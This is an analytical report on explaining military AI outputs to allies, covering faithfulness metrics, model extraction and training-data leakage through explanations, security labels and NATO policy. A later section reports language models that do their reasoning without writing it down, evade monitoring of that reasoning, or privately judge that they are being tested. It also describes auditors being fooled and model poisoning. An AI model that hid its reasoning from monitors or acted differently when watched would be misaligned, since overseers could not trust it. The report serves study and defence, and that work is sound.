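None of these studies varied which ally had supplied the system. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether advice came from a person or an algorithm and how well tested it was, but every adviser was part of the participant's own team. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether B's analysts would trust A's detector less than an identical one from their own country, or whether an explanation would reduce the difference. A simple experiment could test both questions by having analysts from several countries judge the same images with the same labels, changing only the detector's stated country of origin and whether an explanation was included.

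### Why explanations help in some tasks and mislead in others

Whether an explanation helps depends partly on the mistakes people make before they see it. The Israeli participants were wary of AI, so extra detail could help them if the system's recommendations were good. If they had already been approving nearly everything, the same detail could have worsened their over-reliance. A force would need to measure its own analysts' over- and under-reliance before choosing an explanation. A display that corrects one tends to worsen the other unless it helps analysts find errors.

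To help people judge when to rely on a model, an explanation has to look different when the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a well-known success, in which explanations revealed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, which is clearly a bad reason. Their own income model had no such obvious flaw. Its bar chart for a wrong prediction would show age, education and occupation affecting the prediction in plausible ways, much as the chart for a correct prediction would.

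The same could happen with the launcher. A heat map can expose a model that relies on the trees, but if the model confuses launchers with crane trucks because both have a long tube, the map will highlight the tube in both cases. The explanation would accurately show what the model relied on, and because the tube is a sensible feature to use, the analyst would become more confident in a wrong label.

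Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found explanations can encourage misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in that review made users check the output for themselves. For instance, B's analyst might have to identify the vehicle before seeing A's label. This takes time and works only if the analyst can judge the image independently.

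For the crane truck, a count of past errors would help more than a heat map, because it would give the analyst a reason to seek a second source even when the label and the highlighted tube look right. But the count would also reveal what A has been watching and where its detector fails, and A may not want even an ally to know that.

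## Computational tests of explanations: faithfulness and leakage

Country A can test its heat maps without recruiting analysts. To test faithfulness, software can alter the pixels that a map highlights and record whether the model's output changes. Other tests measure leakage, which is how much explanations reveal to an outsider about a secret model or its training data. Country B wants explanations that reflect the model closely, but the closer they are, the more Country A may reveal.

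### Scoring a heat map by altering pixels

If a heat map is faithful, altering the pixels it marks as most important should quickly lower the model's score. Suppose A's detector gives a vehicle a launcher score of 0.90. The software paints over the most highlighted pixels, then the next most highlighted, then the next, and the score falls to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. A common metric, the area over the perturbation curve, averages these drops:

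(1 / (*L* + 1)) × Σ [*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*ₖ)]

Here *f*(*x*₀) is the score for the original image, *f*(*x*ₖ) is the score after *k* rounds of painting, and the sum runs over all *L* rounds. The drops of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 1.40, and dividing by 4 gives 0.35. If the map had highlighted the trees behind the vehicle, the scores might have been 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, and the result would have been about 0.04. Researchers repeat this for many images and report the average.

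The software can also start with the least important pixels. If the map is faithful, the score should then stay almost unchanged, so a low result is better. Another metric is the correlation between the importance that the map gives each pixel and the drop in the score when the software alters only that pixel. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match.

### How far the scores disagree

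These metrics should broadly agree if they all measure faithfulness. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, with funding from the US–UK alliance. They used one neural network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes, such as ship, truck and frog. It classified about 86 per cent of its 10,000 test images correctly. They scored four saliency methods and, for comparison, edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the network.

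The best explanation method depended on the colour used to replace the pixels. When the software altered the most important pixels first and gave them the average colour of the dataset, gradient × input performed best. When it used random colours, SHAP, which is based on the Shapley method, performed best.

The ranking reversed when the test started with the least important pixels. Gradient × input came last, and edge detection was among the best. Edge detection ignores the network, so it cannot be faithful to it, and its high score must have come from something else. Tomsett and colleagues think it came from large areas of plain colour. Edge detection marks these as unimportant, and painting over them removes little that the network needs. A neat outline of the vehicle could also do well in this test, and B's analyst would probably find it convincing.

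The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

One study measured how consistently each metric ranked saliency methods across images. A value of 1 means the metric ranked the methods in the same order for every image, and 0 means the order was random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and edge detection had raised it by consistently ranking near the bottom. Without edge detection, the values ranged from 0.04 to 0.37. The saliency method with the best average score may therefore not produce the best map for the image an analyst is viewing.

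Scores from different metrics were also only weakly correlated for the same maps. Across the four saliency methods, the correlation between the one-pixel metric and the metric that starts with the most important pixels ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. When only the colour used to paint over the pixels changed, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.58 to 0.77, even though the same pixels were altered.

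Part of the problem is that a photograph with 100 pixels greyed out may be unlike anything the network was trained on, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how it processed the original. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network and present their results as an illustration that the metrics can be unreliable. The metrics could be more or less reliable for a military detector working on larger images.

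Another kind of test leaves the image alone and scrambles the network's weights. If the heat map stays the same, it can't have depended on anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies this test to detectors, which are closer to the launcher case because they draw a box around an object as well as naming it. Explanations from one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed. But the paper also describes a dispute over the test. Other researchers had redesigned it, and some methods that failed the original version passed the new one.

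### What "validated" could mean in a contract

A requirement for "validated" explanations is weak unless the contract names the test. The alliance's study used three metrics and two paint colours, which give six possible scores, and a supplier could calculate all six and report the most flattering. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics and checking their reliability on the user's own data and model.

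A stricter clause could name the metrics and the replacement colour, require scores for individual images as well as the average, and require the supplier's explanations to score better than edge detection. It would also have to require new tests whenever the model changed. B could run the tests itself if it had a working copy of A's detector, but would otherwise have to rely on A's figures.

Even then, a good score would support the method in general, not the particular map an analyst is looking at. A proper check would need images for which the correct map is already known. Tomsett and colleagues tried to generate such images but succeeded only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. For now, the tests are better at rejecting a bad method than at certifying a good one. A buyer can reasonably refuse a method whose maps look much the same after the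 network is scrambled.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) cites research showing that a model can detect the artificial inputs LIME uses to generate its explanations, which allows the model's owner to make a biased model look fair during an audit. The US–UK alliance hoped that explanations would expose tampering. They may reveal that an enemy has interfered with some of the training data, but they are less reliable for detecting tampering by a dishonest supplier who controls the whole model and knows how the buyer will inspect it.

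### Why an explanation discloses more than an output

A simple model shows how much an explanation can reveal. Suppose A scores vehicles on the length of the tube in metres, the number of axles, and whether there is camouflage (1 for yes, 0 for no). The model is linear, which means that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

Let the weights *w* be 0.5, 0.2 and 2, and let the constant *b* be −6. The model labels a vehicle a launcher if its score is above zero. A vehicle with an eight-metre tube, four axles and camouflage scores 4 + 0.8 + 2 − 6 = 0.8, so the model labels it a launcher.

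If A shares only the score, B learns one number, which infinitely many other weights could also have produced. A gradient explanation adds how much the score would change for a small change in each input. For a linear model, this gradient is *w*. B then has all three weights and can subtract 6.8 from 0.8 to get *b*, so one explained output discloses the entire model.

The weights show that camouflage adds as much to the score as four metres of tube. Without its paint, the vehicle would score −1.2 and would not get the label. B's analyst would want to know this because it is a good reason to distrust the model, and the launcher's crew would want to know it because it shows them how to avoid the label. The alliance's work on roles had already pointed to this conflict between the people a system targets and those who operate it.

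### Copying a model from its explanations

The gradient of a neural network varies with the input, so one explanation does not reveal the whole model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied how many explanations are needed to reconstruct it. They began by mathematically analysing a small network with one layer of hidden units between its inputs and output. Such a network behaves like a linear model within each of many regions of possible inputs, and a gradient reveals the weights for one region.

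Milli and colleagues proved that the number of outputs with gradient explanations needed to recover this kind of network grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units and does not depend on the number of inputs. Someone who sees only outputs needs more of them by a factor roughly equal to the number of inputs, which for an image is the number of pixels. Larger images therefore make copying harder only for someone without gradients. The proof covers only these small networks.

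They then tested more realistic models. A copy of a network that reads handwritten digits needed 10 gradients to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary outputs. When the same design sorted small colour photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. Much of the difference comes from the size of a gradient. Each digit image has 784 pixels and its gradient has a value for each, so 10 gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers.

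The reduction in queries was smaller for larger networks. Gradients cut the number about tenfold for two well-known designs, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and current detectors may be larger still. But keeping the training data secret offered less protection than A might hope. When the queries used random noise instead of real digits, a copy made from 10 gradients was 84 per cent accurate, while one made from 10,000 ordinary outputs was 71 per cent accurate.

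Milli and colleagues gave the copier exact gradients. B's analyst would see a picture with a limited range of colours, which must disclose less, though the experiments do not show how much less. SmoothGrad, a common way of tidying up heat maps, averages the gradients of several slightly noisy versions of an image. Copies made from its explanations were about as good as those made from raw gradients.

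How much this matters to A depends on what it has already shared. If B already has an unprotected copy of the detector, explanations can't leak it. The risk is greater when A keeps the model and B submits images to it, as on a shared platform. An analyst who asks about a few vehicles a day is unlikely to reconstruct a modern detector, but an account that can request thousands of explanations automatically poses a greater risk.

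Counterfactuals carry a similar risk, although NIST's researchers suggested that they could protect a supplier's intellectual property. Each one marks a point close to the boundary between "launcher" and "tanker". *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses mathematically how the error in a copied model depends on the number of counterfactuals the copier has seen. The counterfactuals need only be reasonably close to the boundary, not the smallest possible changes. A large collection can reveal much of the model's behaviour, even though a single counterfactual may reveal little about its internals.

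### Identifying the training data

The training data may be more sensitive than the model. If an outsider could establish that A had trained its detector on a certain photograph of a missile base, that would prove A possessed the photograph. Identifying training data in this way is known as membership inference. Shokri and colleagues tested on six datasets whether gradient explanations make it possible. Half of the records they asked about came from the model's training set, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

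| Data | Model's accuracy on training records | Model's accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

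The leak arises because a model tends to be more confident about records it was trained on. Small changes to those records barely move its output, so their gradients contain smaller values. The leak occurs only if a model has partly memorised its training data, as the gap between the two accuracy columns suggests for shopping and hospital stays. The models for diabetic patients and census incomes had memorised little, and their explanations leaked nothing.

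The results on photographs are the most relevant to a launcher detector. Both networks had clearly memorised a good deal of their training data, but their gradients did not reveal which images had been used in training because the values varied too much between images. This is reassuring for A, though the pictures were small and the study covers only two image networks. A stronger test, which used the whole explanation rather than a summary of it, also did very poorly on the one set of photographs that Shokri and colleagues tried.

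They also found that releasing an explanation with the model's confidence in each label revealed no more than releasing only the more informative of the two. An explanation therefore adds most to leakage when the supplier withholds the confidence figures. If A gave B only a label and a heat map, believing this was cautious, the map could become the main source of leakage.

Membership inference has a further limit for military data, because an outsider can test only records they already have. An enemy who has never seen A's photograph of the base cannot test whether it was used for training. An ally might have such records. For example, B could have lent A some images for a joint exercise and later want to know whether A had trained on them.

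Explanations that show similar training examples disclose far more, because they put A's own photographs on the screen. Shokri and colleagues studied a related method that displays the training records with the most influence on an output. For data with many features, they could recover almost the entire training set. Unusual records, including those of people from minorities, were particularly exposed. In A's case, an unusual record might be its only photograph of a new type of launcher. These tests used simpler models than a modern detector, but a viewer needs no sophisticated analysis when the explanation itself displays a secret photograph.

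### Defences and their costs

SmoothGrad and LIME explanations leaked less in these tests. Shokri and colleagues could not use either to identify training records better than by guessing. The evidence on LIME is thin, though, because LIME takes several seconds to explain each output, so they tested it on small models trained on 1,000 records each. In that smaller test, ordinary gradients also revealed nothing about the shopping histories, so LIME was clearly safer than gradients only on the hospital data.

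SmoothGrad has stronger results, but it did almost nothing to prevent model copying in the experiments by Milli and colleagues. A supplier could truthfully say that SmoothGrad protects the training data and still have its model copied. Any claim that an explanation is "safe" therefore has to specify what is protected.

The protection may also come with a loss of faithfulness. SmoothGrad and LIME both feed altered inputs to the model, which may behave differently on such unnatural data than on real records. The pixel tests have the same weakness. Shokri and colleagues argue that if a model has memorised its training data, a good explanation should reflect that. In their view, an explanation that does not may be private because it is misleading.

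Another defence, differential privacy, changes the model itself by adding controlled randomness during training, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. Shokri and colleagues warned that training models that were both accurate and private was still difficult, and that nobody knew how the added randomness would affect explanations. Milli and colleagues doubted that differential privacy would prevent copying of the model. Hiding the effect of one photograph does not hide how the detector treats vehicles in general, which is what a copy reproduces.

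The subject has since grown enough to warrant its own survey, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A also has some simple options, such as limiting the number of explanations B can request, blurring the heat map or replacing it with a sentence. Each gives B less information. A blurred map may still distinguish the vehicle from the trees, but not the tube from the boom of a crane, which is the distinction B's analyst needs. A would need to measure how much each explanation leaks, as the alliance's 2020 plan proposed for partners' models, before it could judge whether the loss of detail was worthwhile.

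### Written reasoning from language models

A language model's written reasoning meets NIST's broad definition of an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. One way to test its faithfulness is to edit the reasoning, much like painting over pixels in an image. Suppose the model lists eight wheels and a lifting arm as its reasons for answering "launcher". If it still answers "launcher" after someone changes "lifting arm" to "flat roof", the arm probably had little influence on the answer.

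An unfaithful list can still be useful, because B's analyst can look at the image and count the wheels, whatever the model's real reason was. But the list won't help the analyst discover that the model relied on something not on the list.

That problem is growing, because newer models can do more of their work without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The analyst might receive four sentences from such a model and have no way to tell how much of the computation they cover.

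An explainability requirement could make the problem worse if it rewarded suppliers for reasoning that reads well. A model trained to meet that requirement might learn to keep relying on camouflage without mentioning it in its stated reasoning.

### Reading a language model's internals

Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns a set of internal values into a written description, and the other reconstructs the values from that description alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. A description that omits something important should make the values harder to reconstruct.

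Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents using this method did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the misbehaving model's training data.

These results are stronger evidence than a plausible list of reasons, but they do not guarantee faithfulness. The training rewards recovering the internal values accurately and does not explicitly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with independent methods, which B's analyst could not do in the two minutes before a strike.

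Other tools produce shorter output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It was more reliable than two earlier versions at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. With such a tool, an inspector might see whether the concept "camouflage" was active when a model labelled the vehicle.

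Anthropic's team has moved its main effort from seeking a complete account of how a large model works to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect a model's internal activity has become more urgent, because written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by the end of 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

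Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, the individual units of a network, in models with up to trillions of weights. The evidence includes a result from an older image classifier whose last layer once seemed almost entirely unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the classifier's architecture, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this working hypothesis holds for other image models, it could help engineers learn why a detector confuses launchers with crane trucks. The analyst would still need someone to explain what the findings about thousands of neurons mean for whether to doubt a particular flag.

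All these tools need access to the model's internal values, so a force that receives only text from a partner's language model cannot use them. It can do more with a model whose weights are public, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions of their tool for several such models. Whoever runs a model can also use the tools to learn about its users, because the written descriptions can include facts the model has inferred from context, such as a user's occupation. If B's analysts sent questions to a language model on A's computers, A might be able to read what the model had inferred about them and their mission.

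## Security rules and the release of explanations to allies

Leakage tests can show country A how much an explanation would reveal, but A's security officials decide whether an ally may see it. Governments wrote their release rules for documents, images and messages. Under those rules, a heat map, like any other piece of information, has an owner, a classification and a limited set of readers.

### How a report reaches an ally

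If A wants to send country B a report on the possible missile launcher, the rules described earlier on classification, releasability, need-to-know and originator control all apply.

A can add a national caveat, which restricts who may receive its information or what they may do with it. A caveat might let B's analyst use an image to study an area but not to support a strike.

Exchanges with countries outside an alliance require extra preparation. On 19 November 2026, for example, NATO (2026) concluded an arrangement with Moldova to help protect the classified information they exchange. The standards that make equipment compatible can also be classified. Meduza's *NATO to start sharing classified military info with E.U. and defense industry* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that NATO would start sharing some of its classified standards, which may cover subjects as basic as weapon calibres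 and military terminology.

Authors can work within these limits by writing part of a report for release. Some American intelligence reports have a tear line. The text below it has a lower classification and leaves out how the agency got its information. A's report might describe the drone's sensor and flight path above the line and put only "Probable missile launcher at the crossroads, 14:20" below it. Authors can also label each paragraph or picture with its own classification, called a portion mark.

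To make a passage releasable, the writer removes sources and methods. This works better for conclusions than for explanations, because an explanation of an AI output consists largely of sources and methods. An ally would therefore tend to receive a label such as "launcher" without the reasons for it.

A document's overall marking must also be at least as strict as that of its most sensitive part. If A's model combined a drone image that B may see with an intercepted radio message that B may not, an explanation that described both would take the stricter marking. Fewer allies may therefore be able to read a fuller explanation of an output.

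### Labels that software can read

On many networks, anyone who can log in can open most of what is stored there. NATO is moving towards data-centric security, in which software checks a person's right to see each piece of data. These checks depend on labels. One NATO standardisation agreement, STANAG 4774, sets the format of a confidentiality label, and another, STANAG 4778, covers how to attach it. NATO expects every data asset to carry such security information, and lets the producer decide how easily others can discover the asset, so B's analyst might never learn that a fuller explanation exists.

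Isode (2026), a company that sells military messaging software, reproduces a sample label from CWIX 2025, a trial of whether different nations' systems work together. It contains these entries:

- Security policy: CWIX25
- Classification: SECRET
- Releasable to: AUS
- Created: 18 April 2025
- Review date: 18 April 2034

The security policy defines what the other entries mean and which combinations are valid. When someone tries to open the file, the software compares the label with that person's clearance. An Australian with SECRET clearance can open it, but a New Zealander with the same clearance cannot. The policy also bars some recipients from SECRET material, and Isode's software greys out their names so an officer cannot select them by mistake.

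A label is useful only if it stays with the right data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) provides a way to describe bindings of different types and strengths. For a strong binding, the sender's software calculates a fingerprint of the label and the data and signs it with a secret key. If someone later alters either, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the recipient can check that the label belongs to the data and that neither has changed. The signature does not show that the sender chose the right label or that a signed heat map is faithful to the model.

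STANAG 4778 also allows different labels on different parts of one object. A could put the word "launcher", the heat map and the training photographs in a single file, label each separately, and B's analyst would see only the parts B is allowed to have. This would suit the layered package that the US–UK alliance's researchers proposed in 2018, although Isode's examples are emails and chat messages.

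Messages that cross between networks face a further check. Isode's software for this check can accept only labels that exactly match an approved list. It could therefore block an explanation with an unusual label even if both countries wanted to share it.

Adoption is uneven. NATO's catalogue of security products includes *SDoT Labelling Service 2*, a German-made tool that creates and verifies these labels. But in June 2026 Isode still listed much of its support for them as planned, and it expected some older formats to stay in use for a long time. The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have a parallel standard, ACP 240. It attaches encryption and access rules to each data object, according to Virtru (2025), which sells software for it. Isode reports that this standard was diverging from NATO's until recently. Both companies profit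 from the move to these labels, so their accounts are better evidence of how the labels work than of how many forces use them.

### What officials report from practice

NATO's Maven system is a working example of such controls. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of the team that runs Maven, said that a nation can restrict how NATO uses or passes on its intelligence. The NATO staff responsible for the data then decide how to build those restrictions into the system. If a nation supplies a commercial image tagged "not for targeting", the software can keep it out of the targeting workflow, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore". Lubecke said the restrictions stay cryptographically bound to the data as it moves between systems.

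Lubecke, who helps to build Maven, gave no results from tests of these controls. His example concerns an image, but a model's output is harder to control. If a model used the restricted image to label a vehicle, both the label and its explanation would have to inherit the tag. Otherwise the image could still influence a strike. Lubecke warned that, without a suitable framework, language models working across large collections of data could undermine nations' control over that data.

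Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, said outdated security policies limit allies' ability to share classified information and so hold back NATO's use of AI. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in showing NATO in difficulty, and it attributes the remarks to another publication, Rapporteur, so his exact wording is uncertain.

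The substance of Sputnik's report is plausible. The day before it appeared, Vandier had presented the 32 allies with a plan for a "combat cloud" that should be operational in 2027, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026). A shared cloud is much less useful if its users cannot share its contents, so Vandier has a reason to press for looser rules. NATO had already acknowledged the subject by including "security policy considerations" in the aims of its revised AI strategy.

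Sputnik also reports that Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said in May 2026 that differences between members' AI regulations made it harder to combine their geospatial intelligence, which includes satellite and drone imagery. None of these reported remarks mentions explanations, so they are evidence only of a general obstacle to sharing.

Vandier's complaint and Lubecke's account are compatible. With good labels, a system can apply a release rule quickly and consistently, but the labels do not change how much the rule allows to be shared. If A's policy reserves heat maps for its own citizens, even a perfect labelling system will withhold every heat map from allies.

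### What each explanation would disclose

These officials were talking about data in general, so applying the rules to an explanation of the launcher label requires inference. The table is based on how each form of explanation works, not on any government's release decisions.

| Form | Training images | Sensor resolution | Cues that identify the target | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Not shown | Visible if the map covers the original image in full detail | Shows which part of the vehicle mattered | Exposed when the map highlights the trees |
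| Similar training examples | Shown outright | Visible, including that of other sensors A has used | Suggested by what the examples have in common | Gaps show when no example resembles the vehicle |
| Counterfactual | Not shown | Hinted at by very fine measurements | Stated exactly, such as the length of the tube | Shows how to change the vehicle to avoid the label |
| Readable rules | Not shown | Hinted at by very fine measurements | All of them | Anyone can search the rules for gaps |
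| Written reasoning | Possible if the model describes them | Possible if it mentions tiny details | Those the model chooses to list | Only those it mentions |
| Confidence estimate | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Low scores show which conditions cause trouble |
| Test results | Not shown | Possible if A reports results by altitude | Not shown | Stated directly |

The security risk of an explanation depends on what it adds to the information B already has. B's analyst has the drone image, so a heat map drawn on that copy reveals the cue but nothing new about the sensor. The similar photographs may reveal far more, because a satellite or an agent on the ground could have taken them.

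DAIS ITA lists among its achievements work on defending AI against adversaries who use explanations to develop attacks. A country that releases an explanation to an ally has reason to worry about the ally's security as well as its intentions, since an enemy could steal the explanation from the ally.

Labels protect poorly against disclosure that builds up slowly. Software checks one object at a time, but the leakage experiments showed that a thousand individually harmless heat maps can together reveal a model. *TACTICS* (2015), a paper on military field networks, considered filtering information for coalition partners or making it coarser, and described identifying information that becomes sensitive in combination as a substantial research challenge.

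### Three versions for country B

A could prepare three versions of its explanation in advance. In this invented example, all three contain the label "launcher", a confidence of 80 per cent and A's test results for 400 vehicles that the detector had flagged with about the same confidence. Of these, 320 were launchers, 60 were crane trucks and 20 were other vehicles.

The smallest version contains nothing more. The partly releasable version adds a blurred heat map and the sentence "The output depended mainly on the long object on the vehicle's bed". The full version has a sharp heat map, the three most similar training photographs, a counterfactual and A's list of known faults.

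| Version | B's analyst | B's commander | B's legal adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Can compare the vehicle with A's photographs and known faults. Cannot confirm that the heat map is faithful without access to the model. | Can ask whether this vehicle fits a known fault. Cannot tell whether A's list is complete. | Can review the reasons behind the report. Cannot show them to an inquiry that includes C without A's consent. |
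| Partly releasable | Can see whether the output depended on the vehicle or the background. Cannot tell a tube from a crane's boom on the map. | Can ask whether the stated reason is sensible. Cannot judge how much the missing parts matter. | Can record the reason that A gave. Cannot check whether the withheld material pointed the other way. |
| Confidence with test results | Can compare the detector's usual errors with local traffic. Cannot see why this vehicle received the label. | Can weigh the error rate against the harm of a mistaken strike. Cannot separate this flag from others with the same score. | Can check that the commander knew the error rate. Cannot reconstruct the reason for the flag. |

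Even the smallest version lets B's analyst adjust the test results for local conditions. If the analyst knows that no crane trucks operate in the district, the 60 errors that crane trucks caused in the tests no longer apply, and the chance that the vehicle is a launcher rises from 80 per cent to 320/340, or 94 per cent. If crane trucks are three times as common relative to launchers as they were in the tests, the chance falls to 320/(320 + 180 + 20), or 62 per cent. Both figures assume that the detector otherwise behaves as it did in A's tests.

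The calculation requires A to release the types of error, not just the overall rate. A may hesitate, because an enemy who learned of the errors on crane trucks could disguise a launcher as a crane truck.

The partly releasable version can mislead if A removes the wrong part. In the simple scoring model described earlier, the vehicle would not have received the label without its camouflage. If A considers the camouflage cue secret and cites only the tube and axles, both reasons are true, but B's analyst will not learn that the label also depended on the camouflage. A could reduce this danger by adding that it has withheld a feature and that the label would have been different without it. The analyst would then know to look for a second source, even though A has not named the cue.

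Unlike the analyst, the legal adviser has to ask what further checks B could have made, because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If A withholds its reasons, B may still be able to fly its own drone over the crossroads, in which case the missing explanation would be a weak excuse for a mistaken strike.

If an officer had to review every heat map, the explanation would arrive after the analyst's two minutes were up. A's officials could instead approve a standard format for each version in advance and let software apply the labels. They would still have to review unusual cases, which are also the ones where B most needs an explanation.

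### Substitutes for an explanation

When A cannot release its reasons, B can look for other grounds for relying on the detector. Most of these concern the detector's general performance and do not explain individual flags.

In joint testing, A and B run the detector together on vehicles whose identity they know. B learns how it performs in B's own terrain, including on local crane trucks. The countries need suitable vehicles, flying time and staff, and B may have to reveal some of its own imagery. Even a realistic trial can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one flag in a hundred, the chance that a test of 100 flags misses it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A later update to the model can also make the results obsolete. Trials such as CWIX already bring allies' systems together, but Isode's account of the 2025 event concerns whether those systems can exchange labelled messages, not whether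 a detector is accurate.

It takes much less work for A to send B its existing test report. B then depends on A's choice of test conditions, and a version edited for release may omit the breakdown showing where the detector performs badly. The report would be more useful if it listed the conditions A had not tested, but that list would also be a guide to the detector's weaknesses.

Cleared liaison staff can deal with a single flag. An officer from A, working in B's headquarters, could read the full explanation and advise B's analyst to wait for a second source. The analyst could ask the officer follow-up questions, which a heat map does not allow. But qualified officers are scarce, and B would need several to cover every shift. The analyst would also rely on a person whose reasons are partly secret. If that officer misreads the heat map or is reluctant to criticise a national product, B is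 unlikely to notice.

Independent evaluators could examine the detector on behalf of both countries. They would need clearances from each, access to the detector and enough time to test it, and A might refuse to let outsiders handle its training photographs. Their verdict would be more credible than A's own report, but it would apply only to the version they examined, and B's analyst would still have to decide which of the detector's flags to doubt. If the evaluators came from country C, release rules could also restrict what they told B.

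The countries could also use model sharing to train a detector together without pooling their images. In one of DAIS ITA's methods, partners send a statistical description of their data, which reduces the number of exchanges over a poor connection. Training on B's photographs of local crane trucks could correct a fault in a detector that A had trained alone. B would also receive a working copy of the detector, which it could use to run its own tests and produce its own heat maps.

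Joint training needs computing power and reliable enough links. It also creates a new risk that a partner, or an enemy who has broken into a partner's network, will send an altered model that teaches the shared model to make a mistake the sender has chosen. DAIS ITA worked on defences against this kind of attack. The attack is hard to detect because the partners keep their data private, so neither A nor B can inspect the photographs behind the other's updates.

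## Policy and doctrine texts on explainability

Country B's analyst would have a stronger claim to an explanation if a rule obliged country A to supply one. Between 2019 and 2025, NATO, the European Union's defence agency and several allied governments published texts on trustworthy military AI. Many of them promise systems that people can understand or trace, but few would let B prove that A had broken the promise. In 2026 the United States, the alliance's main supplier of AI, changed course. Neither the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January nor the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), from June, requires AI systems to be explainable or traceable. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

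### NATO's principle and its review board

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, commits the allies to six principles of responsible use. The principle of explainability and traceability calls for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with review procedures and verification at NATO or national level. The principle does not specify who has to understand them. One ally could argue that its detector complies because its engineers understand it and its ministry has tested it, even if another ally's analyst receives only the word "launcher". The loose wording probably made it easier for 30 countries to agree.

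NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. The revision kept the six principles and added the aim of creating an alliance-wide network for testing AI, including centres linked to DIANA, NATO's programme for supporting technology companies. Allies could use these centres to check whether a detector's heat maps accurately show what it relied on, but the revision sets no minimum score for that accuracy.

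NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert, was responsible for that kind of detail. According to NATO's terms of reference for the board, one of its key products would be a certification standard for responsible AI. This standard would govern the process by which a team develops and manages a system. An assessor might check that the engineers had recorded where every training image came from, without checking whether an analyst could understand the output. The people who run NATO's own AI projects also periodically assess themselves against the principles.

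Once issued, the standard would bind NATO's own bodies, but member states could choose whether to use it. It would therefore apply if NATO bought A's detector for one of its headquarters, but not if A supplied the detector directly to B, unless one of them chose to adopt the standard. Under its terms of reference, the board must also avoid raising unnecessary barriers to adopting AI "at the speed of relevance", so NATO was worried about delay well before Washington changed its policy.

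The board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) announced that the standard was due by the end of that year and would turn the principles into concrete checks, "notably in terms of governability, traceability and reliability". Explainability is missing from that list, perhaps because it is harder to check. An assessor can check whether a log exists, but has to decide whom an explanation should satisfy before testing it.

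It is unclear whether NATO finished the standard. No published version is known, though the board could have issued one for internal use. Without a public text, a company cannot show that its product complies and an ally cannot cite the standard in a contract.

### What national and European texts require

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed. It also calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle requires more than the ability to reconstruct an outcome afterwards, but it does not entitle anyone to a reason for a particular output.

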